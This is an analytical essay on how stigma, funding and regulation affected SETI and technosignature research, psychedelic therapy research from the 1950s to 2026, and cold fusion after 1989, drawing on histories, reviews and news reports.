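After the 1993 cut, the SETI Institute raised $7.5 million to continue the part of NASA's survey that covered nearby stars. The donors included Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the founders of Hewlett-Packard. The Institute had to abandon the survey of the whole sky, but by 2004 it had observed about 800 stars.

In 2001, Allen gave $25 million towards a planned array of 350 radio dishes. The Institute raised another $25 million, built 42 dishes and began using them in 2007. In 2011 it had to shut them down for several months when the NSF and California cut their support, although the array cost only about $1.5 million a year to operate. The investor Yuri Milner made the largest pledge, of up to $100 million over ten years for the Breakthrough Listen project. By 2018, the project was spending at far below that rate, according to Wright.

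Donors kept the searches going but supported little training, because much of their money went to organizations outside universities. Their money did more for training when it reached a professor with students. The Planetary Society, a membership organization that Sagan helped found, paid for some of Paul Horowitz's searches at Harvard, and Horowitz trained four of Wright's five doctoral graduates. A donor who wants more researchers should therefore consider funding supervisors and student salaries before telescopes.

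Private money also gave the government a reason not to pay. Kevin Kelly, a former Senate staffer, told the historian Stephen Garber that the SETI Institute's survival disproved the claim that the search depended on Congress. NASA wrote in its 2015 astrobiology strategy that SETI was not part of astrobiology and was "currently well-funded by private sources". Eldadi, Tenenbaum and Loeb (2025), in *From Extraterrestrial Microbes to Alien Intelligence*, call this reasoning circular, since private donors were paying only because the government had stopped. They add that astronomers' review of priorities for the 2020s also left SETI to private funders. Most of these donations came after 1993, so they can't be why NASA first refused to fund SETI, but they made the refusal easier to defend.

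### Technosignatures and astrobiology

Tarter coined the word "technosignatures" in 2007, by analogy with "biosignatures", the signs of life that astrobiologists look for. People had been using "SETI" to mean radio searches, the SETI Institute or the whole field, and the new word clearly covered any kind of alien technology. At a NASA workshop in 2018, Michael New, a senior research official at the agency, said that his colleagues associated "SETI" with the cancelled survey, but that the newer term "doesn't provoke as many antibodies".

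The new name probably helped, but a decade after Tarter introduced it, NASA's calls for proposals still excluded SETI. According to Wright (2024), the immediate cause of the change in 2018 was a House of Representatives bill that would have required NASA to spend $10 million a year on technosignatures. NASA held the workshop to prepare for this. The requirement never became law, but the agency removed most of the exclusions and invited technosignature proposals in two of its grant programmes. The bill used the word "technosignatures", which may have made it easier for politicians to support. NASA had also given its survey a duller name in 1992, but the survey still lasted less than a year under that name.

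Supporters also argued that SETI belonged to the established discipline of astrobiology, which NASA defines as the study of life's origin, evolution, distribution and future in the universe. Wright points out that radio transmissions, industrial pollution and space probes are among the most obvious signs of life on Earth today. Technological life might also spread from star to star, and an artificial signal could be harder to mistake for a natural process than a gas that microbes produce. These are good reasons to let SETI researchers compete for astrobiology grants, but they don't establish how much NASA should spend on SETI, because nobody knows how common microbial or technological life is.

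NASA has accepted part of the argument. In 2019, its Exobiology programme specifically excluded radio and microwave technosignatures. The programme's guidance now describes technosignatures as "specific types of biosignatures" and welcomes research on understanding them. The programme still doesn't invite proposals to search for them, but NASA's stated reason is that it doesn't fund searches for biosignatures in particular places either.

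### The first new grants and the Penn State centre

In 2020, the University of Rochester's Adam Frank received NASA's first grant for technosignatures other than radio signals, according to the university's *Technosignatures hold clues to advanced extraterrestrial life*. His team, which includes Wright, is compiling a library of what telescopes might detect if a planet's inhabitants polluted its air or covered its surface with solar panels. A press release in *New Study to Search Universe for Signs of Technological Civilizations* (Cowing, 2020) also called this the first SETI-specific NASA grant in over three decades. That can't be right, because NASA's own survey had begun only 28 years earlier, and Wright lists four NASA grants since then.

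Wright was already an established expert on planets around other stars when he took up SETI. In 2012 he heard a talk about objects in space at room temperature, and realized that the same telescope data might reveal waste heat from huge alien structures. A magazine article about a strangely dimming star later made him famous for SETI research, although he had done only a little of it. He decided to use the attention. He taught Penn State's first graduate course on SETI in 2018 and became director of a research centre that the university founded in 2020. Donors had promised the centre about $3.5 million from their estates, and its advisers included Aleksander Wolszczan, who co-discovered the first known planets outside the solar system.

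This fits Hollander's account, in which people build a conventional reputation before they do something unusual. Wright then offered students a course, a supervisor and the prospect of a salary, so that they wouldn't have to build a reputation elsewhere first. The centre provided all these things around the time NASA changed its rules, so we can't tell from its growth which mattered most.

Tarter came to SETI by a similar accident. In the 1970s, a colleague at Berkeley had acquired an old computer for a search and needed someone to program it. Somebody remembered that Tarter knew how, and the colleague gave her the Project Cyclops report to read. She and Wright both entered the field because they found that they could do something useful in it, not because it had become respectable. This suggests that recruiters should describe specific tasks to people with the right skills.

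### Would SETI have stayed small anyway?

Nobody has yet found a signal, but searches before 1994 had covered only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Wright cites an estimate that telescopes had spent less than 24 hours in total observing the source of the most famous candidate signal, so they could easily have missed a beacon that flashed once a day. Some people take the lack of a detection as evidence that there is nothing to find, and President Clinton's science adviser, John Gibbons, said in 1994 that earlier searches would probably have detected anything obvious. The lack of a detection is also a poor explanation for the 1993 cut, because the cut came only a year into a ten-year search.

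Wright and Oman-Reagan (2017), in *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI*, compare SETI with the search for dark matter particles, which governments fund despite many null results. The comparison is only partly fair, because astronomers infer dark matter from its gravitational effects, while no observation requires alien technology to explain it. Wright replies that we know technological species can arise, since we are one. But we can infer little from one example about how many others there are.

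Doubts about the odds are a more serious rival explanation. The biologist Ernst Mayr called SETI hopeless. He estimated that about 50 billion species have evolved on Earth and noted that only one developed technology. The physicist James Trefil and the astronomer Robert Rood put the chance of other intelligent life in the galaxy at 3%. Rood later did SETI research anyway, since theory couldn't settle the question.

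A 3% chance of such an important discovery could easily justify a small public programme, but a young astronomer might still prefer to study planets, where she can be sure of finding something. NSF reviewers criticized proposals from Tarter's group because they couldn't promise breakthroughs within a three-year grant. Such concerns would keep some people out even if SETI carried no stigma. Most astrobiologists may believe that intelligent life exists elsewhere, as Eldadi and colleagues emphasize, but they don't necessarily expect to detect it during their careers.

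The 1993 vote had ordinary political causes too. Congress was worried about the deficit and, at about the same time, cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that cost billions and had no giggle factor. NASA had just fought hard to save its space station and had little influence left. Garber adds in the NASA book that SETI used less than 0.1% of the agency's budget, so no big contractor had much reason to lobby for it. Biologists and astronomers did not fully embrace it, and some planetary scientists feared that its troubles would taint their own programme.

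The deficit doesn't explain why NASA still avoided SETI from 1998 to 2001, when the federal budget was in surplus. During those years NASA expanded astrobiology, which hadn't found alien life either. Astrobiology's annual budget has reached about $65 million in recent years, according to Eldadi and colleagues. The two fields aren't perfectly comparable, because astrobiologists can learn a lot about early Earth or hardy microbes without finding life elsewhere. Still, the contrast, together with New's remark and the wording of the grant calls, suggests that NASA stayed away from SETI because of the memory of 1993, long after the original budget pressure had gone.

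The political veto and stigma are therefore overlapping explanations. Ridicule made SETI an easy target, and NASA managers avoided it because they feared another attack. But the scientists who reviewed the field had mostly supported it, so more endorsements could have only a limited effect. In 2019, *NASA Inspector General Audit of the SETI Institute* mildly criticized the lack of funding for technosignature searches. NASA replied in its defense that recent reviews had praised SETI without recommending that the agency pay for it.

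Stigma probably hurt recruitment mainly by limiting funding. Federal grants supported only one or two full-time jobs a year, so even a student who didn't mind being laughed at would have struggled to make a living. Tarter wanted to offer young people more certainty that they could make a career of SETI without "risking everything". More respect from colleagues would have given them that certainty only if it also led to stable funding.

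### UFOs and the object 3I/ATLAS

When Tarter began her career, people immediately associated SETI with UFOs and pseudoscience. She thinks the field gained credibility by holding conferences and publishing its negative results, as other sciences do. Wright and Oman-Reagan doubt that UFOs fully explain the giggle factor, because people take astronomy seriously despite its association with astrology, and physics despite mystical ideas about quantum mechanics. They blame bad science fiction for much of the problem, but offer no measurements. At a talk in June 2025, Wright asked the audience what they imagined when he mentioned extraterrestrial life, and one person answered "Little green men" with a chuckle (Penn State, 2025).

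UFOs have recently received more official attention and, as the faculty surveys found, some interest from professors. As of 2026, technosignature researchers were still avoiding association with UFO research. They might benefit from the association if better data made UFO research respectable, but for now its worse reputation could damage theirs.

A similar dispute began within astronomy after a telescope survey discovered 3I/ATLAS in July 2025. It was the third known object to enter the solar system from interstellar space. NASA and most astronomers identified it as a comet, but the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb argued publicly that it might be alien technology. With Eldadi and Tenenbaum, he also used it as an example of how stigma had harmed science. The object was due to pass closest to the Sun on 29 October, on the opposite side from Earth, and no spacecraft was in place to intercept it.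 Meanwhile, the United States planned to spend over $10 billion on the Habitable Worlds Observatory, a space telescope that will look for signs of microbes on distant planets.

The example is weaker than it looks. Comet scientists would also have liked to intercept 3I/ATLAS, so the lack of a spacecraft is not good evidence of prejudice against looking for aliens. The $10 billion is also not just for finding microbes, because a telescope that analyses the air of distant planets might also detect industrial pollution of the kind Frank's team is cataloguing.

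It is too early to say whether the dispute has helped or harmed the field. Loeb's claims brought it publicity, and a senior professor at Harvard can withstand the controversy. A graduate student looking for a first job has less protection if colleagues associate technosignatures with unlikely claims about a comet. The effect should become clearer over the next few years from how many young researchers apply for NASA's technosignature grants, and how reviewers score their proposals compared with those on biosignatures.

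## Case history: psychedelic research

Psychedelic research, unlike SETI, was once a large field. LSD reached the United States in 1949, and for over a decade psychiatrists studied it much as they would any promising drug. Its Swiss manufacturer, Sandoz, could send it to any qualified researcher who signed a statement about their facilities and supervision. Governments awarded more than 130 grants for clinical studies of psychedelics in the 1950s, according to *The historical opposition to psychedelic research and implications for credibility in psychiatry* (Koning, Chu and Brietzke, 2024). More than 40,000 people received LSD between 1950 and 1965 (Petranker, Anderson and Farb, 2020, *Psychedelic Research and the Need for Transparency*).

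Psychiatrists mainly used LSD in two ways. In psycholytic therapy, patients took low or medium doses over many sessions, which helped them recall and discuss painful memories. In psychedelic therapy, which Canadian psychiatrists developed for alcoholism, a patient prepared intensively for a single large dose. The therapists hoped it would cause a mystical experience that changed the patient's outlook. They reported that half of their chronic alcoholic patients improved, but their studies had no control groups, which was normal at the time.

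### Why the trials stopped

Most histories blame scandal for the decline of psychedelic research. In 1963 Harvard dismissed the psychologists Timothy Leary and Richard Alpert, whose research had turned into heavy informal drug use with colleagues and students. Leary went on to urge the public to "turn on, tune in, drop out", and newspapers reported psychoses and suicides among LSD users. Congress restricted the drug in 1965, made possession a crime in 1968, and put it in Schedule I, the strictest legal category, in 1970. On this account, careful psychiatrists left because of the drug's reputation, and the law stopped the rest. Some researchers did say they left because of the controversy, which had made it harder for them to get grants and LSD.

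The historian Matthew Oram argues in *Efficacy and Enlightenment* (2012) that this is only part of the explanation, and that difficulties with the research itself "played an equal role". In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, Congress required companies to prove in controlled trials that a new drug worked before they could sell it. Ideally, neither patients nor doctors in such trials would know who had received the drug, but patients can usually tell whether they have taken LSD. LSD therapists also believed that the benefit came from the preparation, the setting and the experience, and that the drug did little without them.

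Researchers who designed strict trials often left out most of the therapy. The US National Institute of Mental Health funded four trials of LSD for alcoholism between 1963 and 1968. The first two offered no psychotherapy beyond occasional reassurance, according to *A Systematic Review of Reporting Practices in Psychedelic Clinical Trials*. In one of the other two, Arnold Ludwig's team gave patients little preparation, and only 8.4% had a mystical experience. The team found no benefit, and in 1970 the American Psychiatric Association gave it an award for its methods. Charles Savage, who worked on a rival trial at Spring Grove State Hospital in Maryland, complained that Ludwig's team had tested psychedelic therapy in name only.

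The Spring Grove team kept the therapy, giving 117 alcoholic patients about 20 hours of preparation and then either a high dose of LSD or a dose one ninth as large, which patients could still feel. Six months later, the team considered the drinking problem essentially solved in 53% of the high-dose patients and 33% of the low-dose patients. After 18 months the figures were 54% and 47%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. In 1974 the NIMH reported that LSD had no therapeutic use.

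*Prohibited or regulated?* (Oram, 2016) uses files from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to reconstruct how researchers lost access to LSD. In 1963 Sandoz limited its supplies to hospital projects with government backing, possibly because of Leary. The number of investigators it sponsored then grew from 17 to about 70 by 1966, three years after Harvard dismissed him. In April 1966 Sandoz withdrew altogether, and the number of research programmes soon fell to nine.

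Sandoz said it was leaving because of the growing misuse of LSD. But officials had known since late 1965 that the company planned to withdraw because its patent had expired. The NIMH had discussed paying all the costs if Sandoz stayed. When the company left, government agencies arranged for 12 investigators to keep their LSD while they applied for permission in their own names.

The new rules could stop an experienced researcher without anyone forbidding the research. Harold Abramson, a New York psychiatrist, had worked with LSD since 1951 and still had a supply of it. To continue treating patients, he needed to submit safety data that only Sandoz had. Sandoz had already given the data to the FDA, but in confidence, so the FDA would not consult its own files for him, and it rejected his application in 1965. Reputation also mattered. An FDA official sent an inspector to visit Abramson partly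 because she had heard he was "rather an LSD enthusiast".

Oram also points out that amphetamines caused a similar outcry at the time and the same laws restricted them, yet doctors went on prescribing them. The comparison is useful but uneven, because amphetamines were already established medicines with companies selling them, while LSD had never got past the experimental stage. In his later book, *The Trials of Psychedelic Therapy*, Oram goes further and calls doubt about whether LSD worked the most significant issue.

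Another, simpler explanation is that the treatment didn't work for long. Passie and van Elk (2026), in *Psychedelic therapy without durable effects*, reviewed 11 controlled studies from 1965 to 1977 and concluded that most found no improvement lasting beyond a few weeks. Oram thinks the trials were poorly suited to the treatment, whereas Passie and van Elk think they were good by the standards of their time and deserve more attention. Their summary may be a little harsh, since the Spring Grove patients still showed a benefit after six months. In a 2012 meta-analysis of six trials of LSD for alcoholism, Teri Krebs and Pål-Ørjan Johansen found that 59% of patients on LSD had improved at the first follow-up, compared with 38% of the others. That benefit had also faded by a year.

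The NIMH's records of grant applications might show whether discredit or the trial standards were the main obstacle to LSD research. After 1966 the institute had LSD to distribute. If discredit was the main obstacle, researchers should have stopped applying, especially younger ones who had not yet worked in the field. If the trial standards were, researchers should have kept applying and been rejected over their methods. Historians could also look at barbiturates, which psychiatrists had given patients to help them recall traumas. If research on that treatment also faded after 1962, without a scandal like the one around Leary, his scandal may not have been needed to end LSD therapy.

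The evidence so far suggests that Sandoz's departure caused the sudden fall in 1966 and that disappointing results had a lot to do with the end in the 1970s. Neither explains well why almost nobody ran even a small trial for more than a decade afterward. A treatment that fails in chronic alcoholics might still help people who are anxious about dying, for example. The law and the field's reputation are more plausible obstacles for that period. Koning and colleagues argue that Schedule I status also perpetuates itself, because it is given to drugs presumed to have little or no medical use and then makes it hard to do the studies that could show otherwise.

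### Permission, private money and a respected investigator

The return of psychedelic research began with a study by Rick Strassman, a psychiatrist at the University of New Mexico. He wanted only to measure how DMT, a short-acting psychedelic, affected the bodies and minds of people who had already used such drugs, not to treat anyone. He spent about two years getting permission, and from 1990 to 1995 he gave some 400 doses to about 60 volunteers. In 1992, an FDA advisory committee supported judging research on hallucinogens by the same standards as research on other drugs.

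Strassman had shown that the law allowed more research than most scientists assumed, since DMT was still in Schedule I. But few followed him at first. Researchers still needed money for their studies, and three private organizations did much to help them pay for the work. Rick Doblin had founded the Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies (MAPS) in 1986, and it concentrated on MDMA (ecstasy). The chemist David Nichols and other scientists set up the Heffter Research Institute in 1993, and it mostly supported work on psilocybin. The software executive Bob Jesse started the Council on Spiritual Practices the same year, and its interest was religious experience.

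Approval also remained slow, and the drugs remained expensive. MAPS needed more than four years to get a trial of MDMA approved in Canada. Koning and colleagues cite a price of $12,000 for a gram of psilocybin made to order. A 25-milligram dose would therefore cost $300, and a trial that treats 100 people once would need $30,000 of the drug. A young researcher without a grant could not afford this, though a well-funded laboratory could.

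The study that most improved the field's reputation came from Johns Hopkins University in 2006. Its leader, Roland Griffiths, had spent decades on conventional research into sedatives and caffeine. His team recruited 36 people who had never taken a hallucinogen and regularly took part in religious or spiritual activities. Thirty of them received a high dose of psilocybin in one session and the stimulant methylphenidate (Ritalin) in another, two months apart and in random order. The other six received methylphenidate twice before they received psilocybin, so that volunteers and staff couldn't easily work out by elimination which drug was given in a session.

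On the team's questionnaire, 22 of the 36 volunteers had a "complete" mystical experience after psilocybin, compared with four after methylphenidate. Two months later, two-thirds ranked the psilocybin session among the five most meaningful experiences of their lives. Nearly a third had felt strong or extreme fear during that session. The participants were religious people who had volunteered for a study of altered states of consciousness, so their reactions don't reliably indicate how typical patients would react.

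The journal *Psychopharmacology* published the study with invited commentaries from four established scientists. Charles Schuster had directed the National Institute on Drug Abuse, and Herbert Kleber had been a senior White House drug official. Solomon Snyder was a famous neuroscientist, and Nichols was the only psychedelics specialist among them. Readers were unlikely to suspect Schuster or Kleber of being biased enthusiasts like those in Morris's model, so their support should have counted for more than Nichols's.

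Like Wright in SETI, Griffiths fits Hollander's account. But his study had advantages besides a famous leader, including a careful design and a co-author, William Richards, who had treated patients with LSD in Maryland in the 1970s. We can't tell how much each advantage helped.

Donors responded sooner than the government. In 2019 Johns Hopkins opened a centre for psychedelic research with $17 million in private gifts. The NIH funded no clinical trials of psychedelics between 2006 and 2020, according to a review that Passie and van Elk cite. In 2021, 15 years after the commentaries, it gave Johns Hopkins about $4 million to test psilocybin as a treatment for smoking, its first grant in half a century for research on a classic psychedelic as a therapy.

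Passie and van Elk also mention a survey in which psychedelic researchers thought their applications succeeded about as often as the average NIH application, yet many believed that public money was harder to get for psychedelic therapy than for other treatments. They may have overestimated the difficulty. Researchers whose applications kept failing may also have left the field before the survey.

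### Leary as a warning

In *Acid Revival* (2020), the sociologist Danielle Giffort examined how the new researchers won acceptance. In her account, they held up Leary as an example of what a psychedelic scientist should not be. He took the drugs with his subjects, abandoned controlled experiments and preached to the public, so they presented themselves as sober and cautious and talked about methods. Researchers still invoke his example, and a recent paper on their own drug use is titled "Should we be leery of being Leary?"

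Blaming Leary for the field's bad reputation was probably good strategy, because it implied that the drugs and most of the people who had studied them were respectable. It is less reliable as history. If Leary ruined the field, better-behaved researchers should succeed. But if Oram or Passie and van Elk are right, researchers also have to solve the problems that defeated Savage and his colleagues, such as how to keep participants from knowing that they have taken a powerful drug.

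Leary was not the only psychedelic researcher to draw criticism. In 1964 Jonathan Cole, who ran the NIMH's drug research centre, co-wrote a paper warning that psychedelic researchers' excessive enthusiasm might be distorting their results. But a year later he called the meeting with Sandoz to try to keep LSD available, because he saw some evidence of benefit.

### The refusal of MDMA therapy

In 2017 the FDA gave MDMA therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder a "breakthrough" designation, which entitles a company to extra guidance. By 2024 Lykos Therapeutics, which grew out of MAPS, had finished two large trials and applied for approval. In the second trial, 71% of patients who received MDMA with therapy no longer met the criteria for the disorder, compared with 48% of those who received a placebo with the same therapy.

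But 94% of the MDMA group and 75% of the placebo group correctly guessed which they had taken. This matters because hope and disappointment can affect how people feel. Suppose, hypothetically, that a drug has no effect, but patients who realize they took it expect to recover and improve by eight points, while those who realize they got the placebo improve by four. The trial would then show a four-point benefit.

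In August 2024 the FDA refused approval and asked for another trial. Some supporters accused it of choosing politics over science. Yale Journal on Regulation's *Psychedelics and FDA Approval* (2026) rejects this and argues that the trials were badly designed, and that the agency had already pointed out the flaws and suggested ways to fix them. The breakthrough designation is also evidence against prejudice, since an agency that disliked psychedelics would have been unlikely to offer help.

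Lykos could reasonably reply that the FDA had formally agreed to its trial plan in 2017, and that the people rating patients' symptoms did not know who had received MDMA. Blinding the raters protects against their bias, but not against patients who report feeling better because they know they got the drug. The FDA also objected that the company had not properly recorded some effects, such as euphoria, that could indicate a potential for abuse, and Lykos was more to blame for this problem.

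Researchers' own drug use makes these concerns harder to dismiss. In a survey by Jylkkä and Mustamo, most of the psychedelic researchers who replied had taken the drugs and agreed that such experience could bias results. Some therapists argue that having taken the drugs helps them guide patients. In the 1960s a Californian research foundation used the same argument to defend its use of engineers as LSD therapists, but the FDA rejected the argument.

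### Where the field stands in late 2026

The United States has not yet approved a classic psychedelic as a medicine. Compass Pathways completed its application for psilocybin in treatment-resistant depression on 9 November 2026, after trials with more than 1,000 participants. Kuntz (2026), in *NDA Submission Complete*, reports that in one of these trials, 39% of patients on the full dose had at least a 25% reduction in symptoms six weeks into the study. That is a low bar, because antidepressant trials usually count only a 50% reduction as a response. In an earlier trial, patients who took one dose improved by 3.6 points more than the placebo group on a 60-point scale. The drug may well work, but expectation alone could produce a difference that small.

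Two competitors are close behind or slightly ahead. Psychedelic Alpha's *Usona Files Psilocybin for Depression NDA as Race With Compass Tightens* (2026) reports that the non-profit Usona Institute has also applied for approval of psilocybin, though neither Usona nor the FDA has confirmed it. Lykos, now called Resilient Pharmaceuticals, resubmitted its MDMA application in the summer. Derman's *Q3 2026 Recap* (2026) notes that a form of LSD called DT120 succeeded in a late-stage trial for anxiety.

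Politicians now want faster access to psychedelics. An executive order in April 2026 directed the health department to speed up access to treatments for serious mental illness, and the FDA then gave Compass and Usona vouchers for reviews lasting only one or two months. The agency has since reportedly shelved the voucher programme (*What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews*, Psychiatric Times, 2026). A standard review of Compass's application would end between about September and November 2027. Even after approval, the government would have to move the product out of Schedule I before anyone could sell it. Critics of the vouchers worried about political influence on the reviews, and a rushed approval could damage the field's credibility if the drug later disappointed.

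Public funding has grown from almost nothing. In December 2024 the Department of Veterans Affairs announced about $1.5 million for a trial of MDMA therapy, its first such funding since the 1960s, and in 2025 Texas set aside $50 million for trials of the psychedelic ibogaine. Companies and their investors still pay for the largest trials, and the field looks fairly ordinary to them. *Will the first approved psychedelic become a blockbuster?* (Parrish, 2026) discusses prices and insurance coverage, and *To Wall Street, psychedelics biotechs are more teammates than rivals* (Bell, 2026) reports analysts' view that one company's success helps the others.

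### Did respectability silence the critics?

People in a field that has only just become respectable have reasons to hide its problems. They may fear that one scandal will bring back the old restrictions, and by 2024 some also had an approval or an investment at stake. That year the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an independent American organization that assesses treatments, reported concerns that people involved in the MDMA trials had felt pressure to report good outcomes and keep quiet about bad ones. *Psychopharmacology*, the journal that had published Griffiths's study, retracted three papers on MDMA because of unethical conduct at one trial site. The authors knew about the misconduct when they submitted the papers but did not disclose it.

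Researchers can reply that much of the sharpest criticism comes from inside the field. Petranker and colleagues, who were running a psychedelic research programme in Toronto, warned that believers and investors could both distort the evidence. They described offers of illegally grown drugs and of money with unclear conditions. They recommended that researchers publish their plans before looking at the data, share the data afterwards, and repeat one another's studies. Passie and van Elk, who also work on psychedelics, told their colleagues in 2026 that the founding studies of psychedelic therapy had mostly failed to show a lasting benefit.

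Researchers may criticize the field openly and still hold back bad news about particular trials, because it is safer to criticize a field in general than to report a colleague's misconduct in a trial on which a company depends. Respectability also brought in regulators, journalists and rival companies, who had little reason to examine the field when it was tiny. To test whether researchers are holding back bad news, someone could compare registered psychedelic trials with trials of ordinary antidepressants and count how many in each group were never published, or were published with a different main outcome from the one registered.

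## Case history: cold fusion after 1989

Cold fusion began on 23 March 1989, when Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a University of Utah press conference that they had produced nuclear fusion on a tabletop. Most physicists think the claim is false. Fleischmann and Pons had run an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen, using palladium and platinum electrodes. The palladium absorbed deuterium, and some cells then gave off bursts of heat, lasting for days, that seemed too large for the current or any chemical reaction to explain. They concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal. If they were right, their discovery offered a cheap, clean and almost unlimited source of energy.

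### Why physicists doubted it

*Whatever Happened to Cold Fusion?* (Goodstein, 1994) explains the main objections. Goodstein was a Caltech physicist with close friends on both sides of the dispute.

Deuterium nuclei repel each other and fuse only if they get very close. Quantum mechanics occasionally lets nuclei that start further apart fuse, but at their normal spacing in a deuterium molecule, this happens at least 10⁴⁰ times too rarely to explain the claimed heat. The fusion rate depends so strongly on distance that bringing the nuclei ten times closer would make up the difference, but nobody knew how a piece of metal could do that.

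The heat also came without the expected radiation. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they release a neutron about half the time and form tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, about as often. Only about once in a million times do they form ordinary helium and a gamma ray. Fusion of this kind that produced one watt of heat would also release roughly 850 billion neutrons a second. A colleague of Goodstein said that if the claim were true, Fleischmann and Pons would both be dead.

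Defenders reply that fusion in a metal may be a different process. Chubb (2010), in *Cold fusion and reproducibility*, argued that it makes helium without energetic particles or gamma rays. The metal would then have to absorb the energy, perhaps as vibrations. Goodstein thought this implausible, because atoms in a crystal respond about a billion times too slowly to affect a fusing nucleus. He acknowledged that crystals influence nuclei in the Mössbauer effect, where a whole crystal takes up the recoil from a gamma ray. But that happens only in reactions that are much slower and release much less energy, and the crystal doesn't change what the nucleus emits.

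Fleischmann and Pons also damaged their own case. The Breakthrough Institute's *Fusion Runs Hot and Cold*, a 2023 essay by a cold fusion researcher, describes how their first manuscript reported gamma rays at about 2.5 million electronvolts, although neutrons from fusion should have produced them at 2.2 million. After someone pointed this out at a seminar, the published version showed the peak at 2.2 million. Physicists at MIT then showed that the peak had the wrong shape.

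### The rejection

Laboratories around the world rushed to repeat the experiment, and most found nothing. On 1 May, less than six weeks after the press conference, Nathan Lewis and Steven Koonin of Caltech presented their team's results to the American Physical Society in Baltimore. Fleischmann and Pons had not stirred their cells, so their thermometer might have been in a hot spot. They had not run the same experiment with ordinary water, which shouldn't produce fusion. The cells might also have stored chemical energy during long quiet periods and released it in bursts. Eight of the nine main speakers at the meeting declared the subject dead.

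Messinger and colleagues object that most of the failed attempts were not true replications, because Fleischmann and Pons had published too few details for anyone to copy their work. The two chemists reportedly said that only 10–20% of their cathodes (the palladium electrodes) produced heat, while a well-known test at MIT used just one. If that rate was right, a single cathode would show nothing at least 80% of the time, and a laboratory would need to test 14 to 29 for a 95% chance of seeing the effect.

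This criticism is fair for a single experiment but weaker against many failures in many laboratories. *Nature* also published a study that used Fleischmann and Pons's own equipment and found no sign of fusion. But the electrochemist Michael McKubre, a leading figure in the field, knew of only one team that had tried to copy the original experiment exactly, and that team reported excess heat.

The US government's verdict was milder than the speeches in Baltimore. In November 1989, a Department of Energy panel found no convincing evidence of a useful energy source and advised against a special research programme, but it was sympathetic to modest funding for careful experiments. Its co-chair, the Nobel laureate Norman Ramsey, had threatened to resign unless the report admitted that nobody could yet prove or disprove all the claims. He also pointed out that supporters could dismiss any negative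 result, since they said their experiments failed unpredictably for unknown reasons, and this is still a problem.

In March 1990 David Lindley, an editor at *Nature*, asked whether "unrestrained mockery" would have ended cold fusion sooner. *Demarcating Science*, a 2009 thesis, argues that critics used social and political criteria to exclude the field because they lacked technical criteria that could settle the matter. This understates the technical case against cold fusion, which was strong within weeks of the 1989 announcement. Mockery added nothing to that case, but it gave even scientists who were curious about later results a reason to stay away.

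### What exclusion did inside the field

By December 1993, cold fusion looked like a normal science to outsiders, with a conference in Hawaii that Goodstein says had 250 scientists and more than 150 papers. But refereed journals almost never published such papers, so few outsiders checked them. Researchers in the field also rarely criticized one another, because they felt under siege and didn't want to help their opponents. Goodstein wrote that "crackpots flourish" in these conditions, which made things worse for the serious researchers.

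Several cold fusion groups ran control experiments with ordinary water and found no heat, as they had hoped. Other groups did find heat, which suggested that something other than deuterium fusion was causing it. When Francesco Scaramuzzi reported both results to the physics faculty in Rome, he said only that the second set had "not been consolidated". In an ordinary field, rivals would have tried to find out who was wrong.

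Goodstein firmly believed the theoretical arguments against cold fusion, yet Scaramuzzi's equipment and data impressed him, as did reports that heat nearly always appeared once the palladium held more than 0.85 deuterium atoms per palladium atom. He thought the experiments needed examination by "accomplished rivals intent on proving them wrong". The lack of such scrutiny hurt sceptics too, because if the 0.85 threshold was a mistake, a competent critic might have exposed it in 1994 and saved other people years of work.

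Secrecy, as well as stigma, contributed to the lack of scrutiny. Many researchers kept their methods secret because they hoped to make a fortune. McKubre admitted in 2017 that he had done so too, and thought secrecy had badly held back the field.

Cold fusion research did not always lack money. Japan's trade ministry committed $30 million over four years to research that included cold fusion, and a Toyota subsidiary built Fleischmann and Pons a laboratory in France. Yet in 2021 ARPA-E, the US agency for early-stage energy research, still knew of no widely accepted experiment that produced the effect on demand. A shortage of money can't fully explain this, so either the effect isn't real or it is very hard to produce.

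The damage to a scientist's reputation also depended on where they worked. Scaramuzzi announced his fusion results in April 1989 and became a celebrity in Italy. Within days, parliament approved his agency's overdue funding. The agency also gave him a promotion that he had missed for years because he refused to join a political party. Its prestige now rested partly on cold fusion, so it could hardly make him stop.

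### Two eminent supporters

Julian Schwinger, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on quantum electrodynamics, tried to work out how cold fusion might happen but took no position on whether Fleischmann and Pons were right. In August 1989 he sent *Physical Review Letters* a paper that suggested several critical experiments. The reviewers complained that he had not proved his assumptions. Schwinger, who had expected some difficulty but not "contempt", resigned from the American Physical Society, which publishes the journal. He kept working on the idea until he died in 1994, and his biographers later wrote that his openness to cold fusion "may have been unfortunate".

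Schwinger's reputation may have had more influence in private. John Huizenga, who co-chaired the 1989 panel with Ramsey, suspected that Ramsey had insisted on softening its report out of respect for Schwinger and Willis Lamb, another Nobel laureate who had proposed a mechanism for cold fusion.

Robert Duncan was vice chancellor for research at the University of Missouri and an expert in measuring energy. In 2009 the television programme *60 Minutes* asked him to examine experiments at an Israeli laboratory. He had assumed that cold fusion had long been debunked, but after two days there he concluded that the excess heat was real. After the broadcast, an angry professor from an Ivy League university refused to go through the data with him and called people in the field charlatans. Duncan later founded a cold fusion laboratory at Missouri, which opened in 2012 with $5.5 million from donors.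 He then moved to Texas Tech University.

Hollander's theory predicts that people of high standing can be unconventional without being penalised for it. Neither man seems to have lost a job over cold fusion, so in that sense their standing protected them. But it didn't make sceptical colleagues listen. Schwinger's name did not get his paper accepted, although a laureate's name greatly improved the reviews of a finance paper in the experiment by Huber's team. Schwinger's reviewers may still have had scientific reasons for rejecting his paper, since it offered a theory of an effect that probably doesn't exist.

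Even writing about the field could meet resistance. Price prepared an essay on cold fusion for an annual collection of Australian science writing, but a physicist on the committee vetoed it. Price saw the veto as an example of the reputation trap, although the physicist may have objected to the essay's favourable account of an unproven reactor.

### The partial return

In 2004 the Department of Energy reviewed cold fusion again, at the request of researchers in the field. A third of its 18 reviewers were at least somewhat convinced by the evidence for nuclear reactions, and nearly all of them thought agencies should consider well-designed proposals. But the department funded none until 2023, according to the Breakthrough Institute. Officials may have feared ridicule, or they may have received few competitive proposals.

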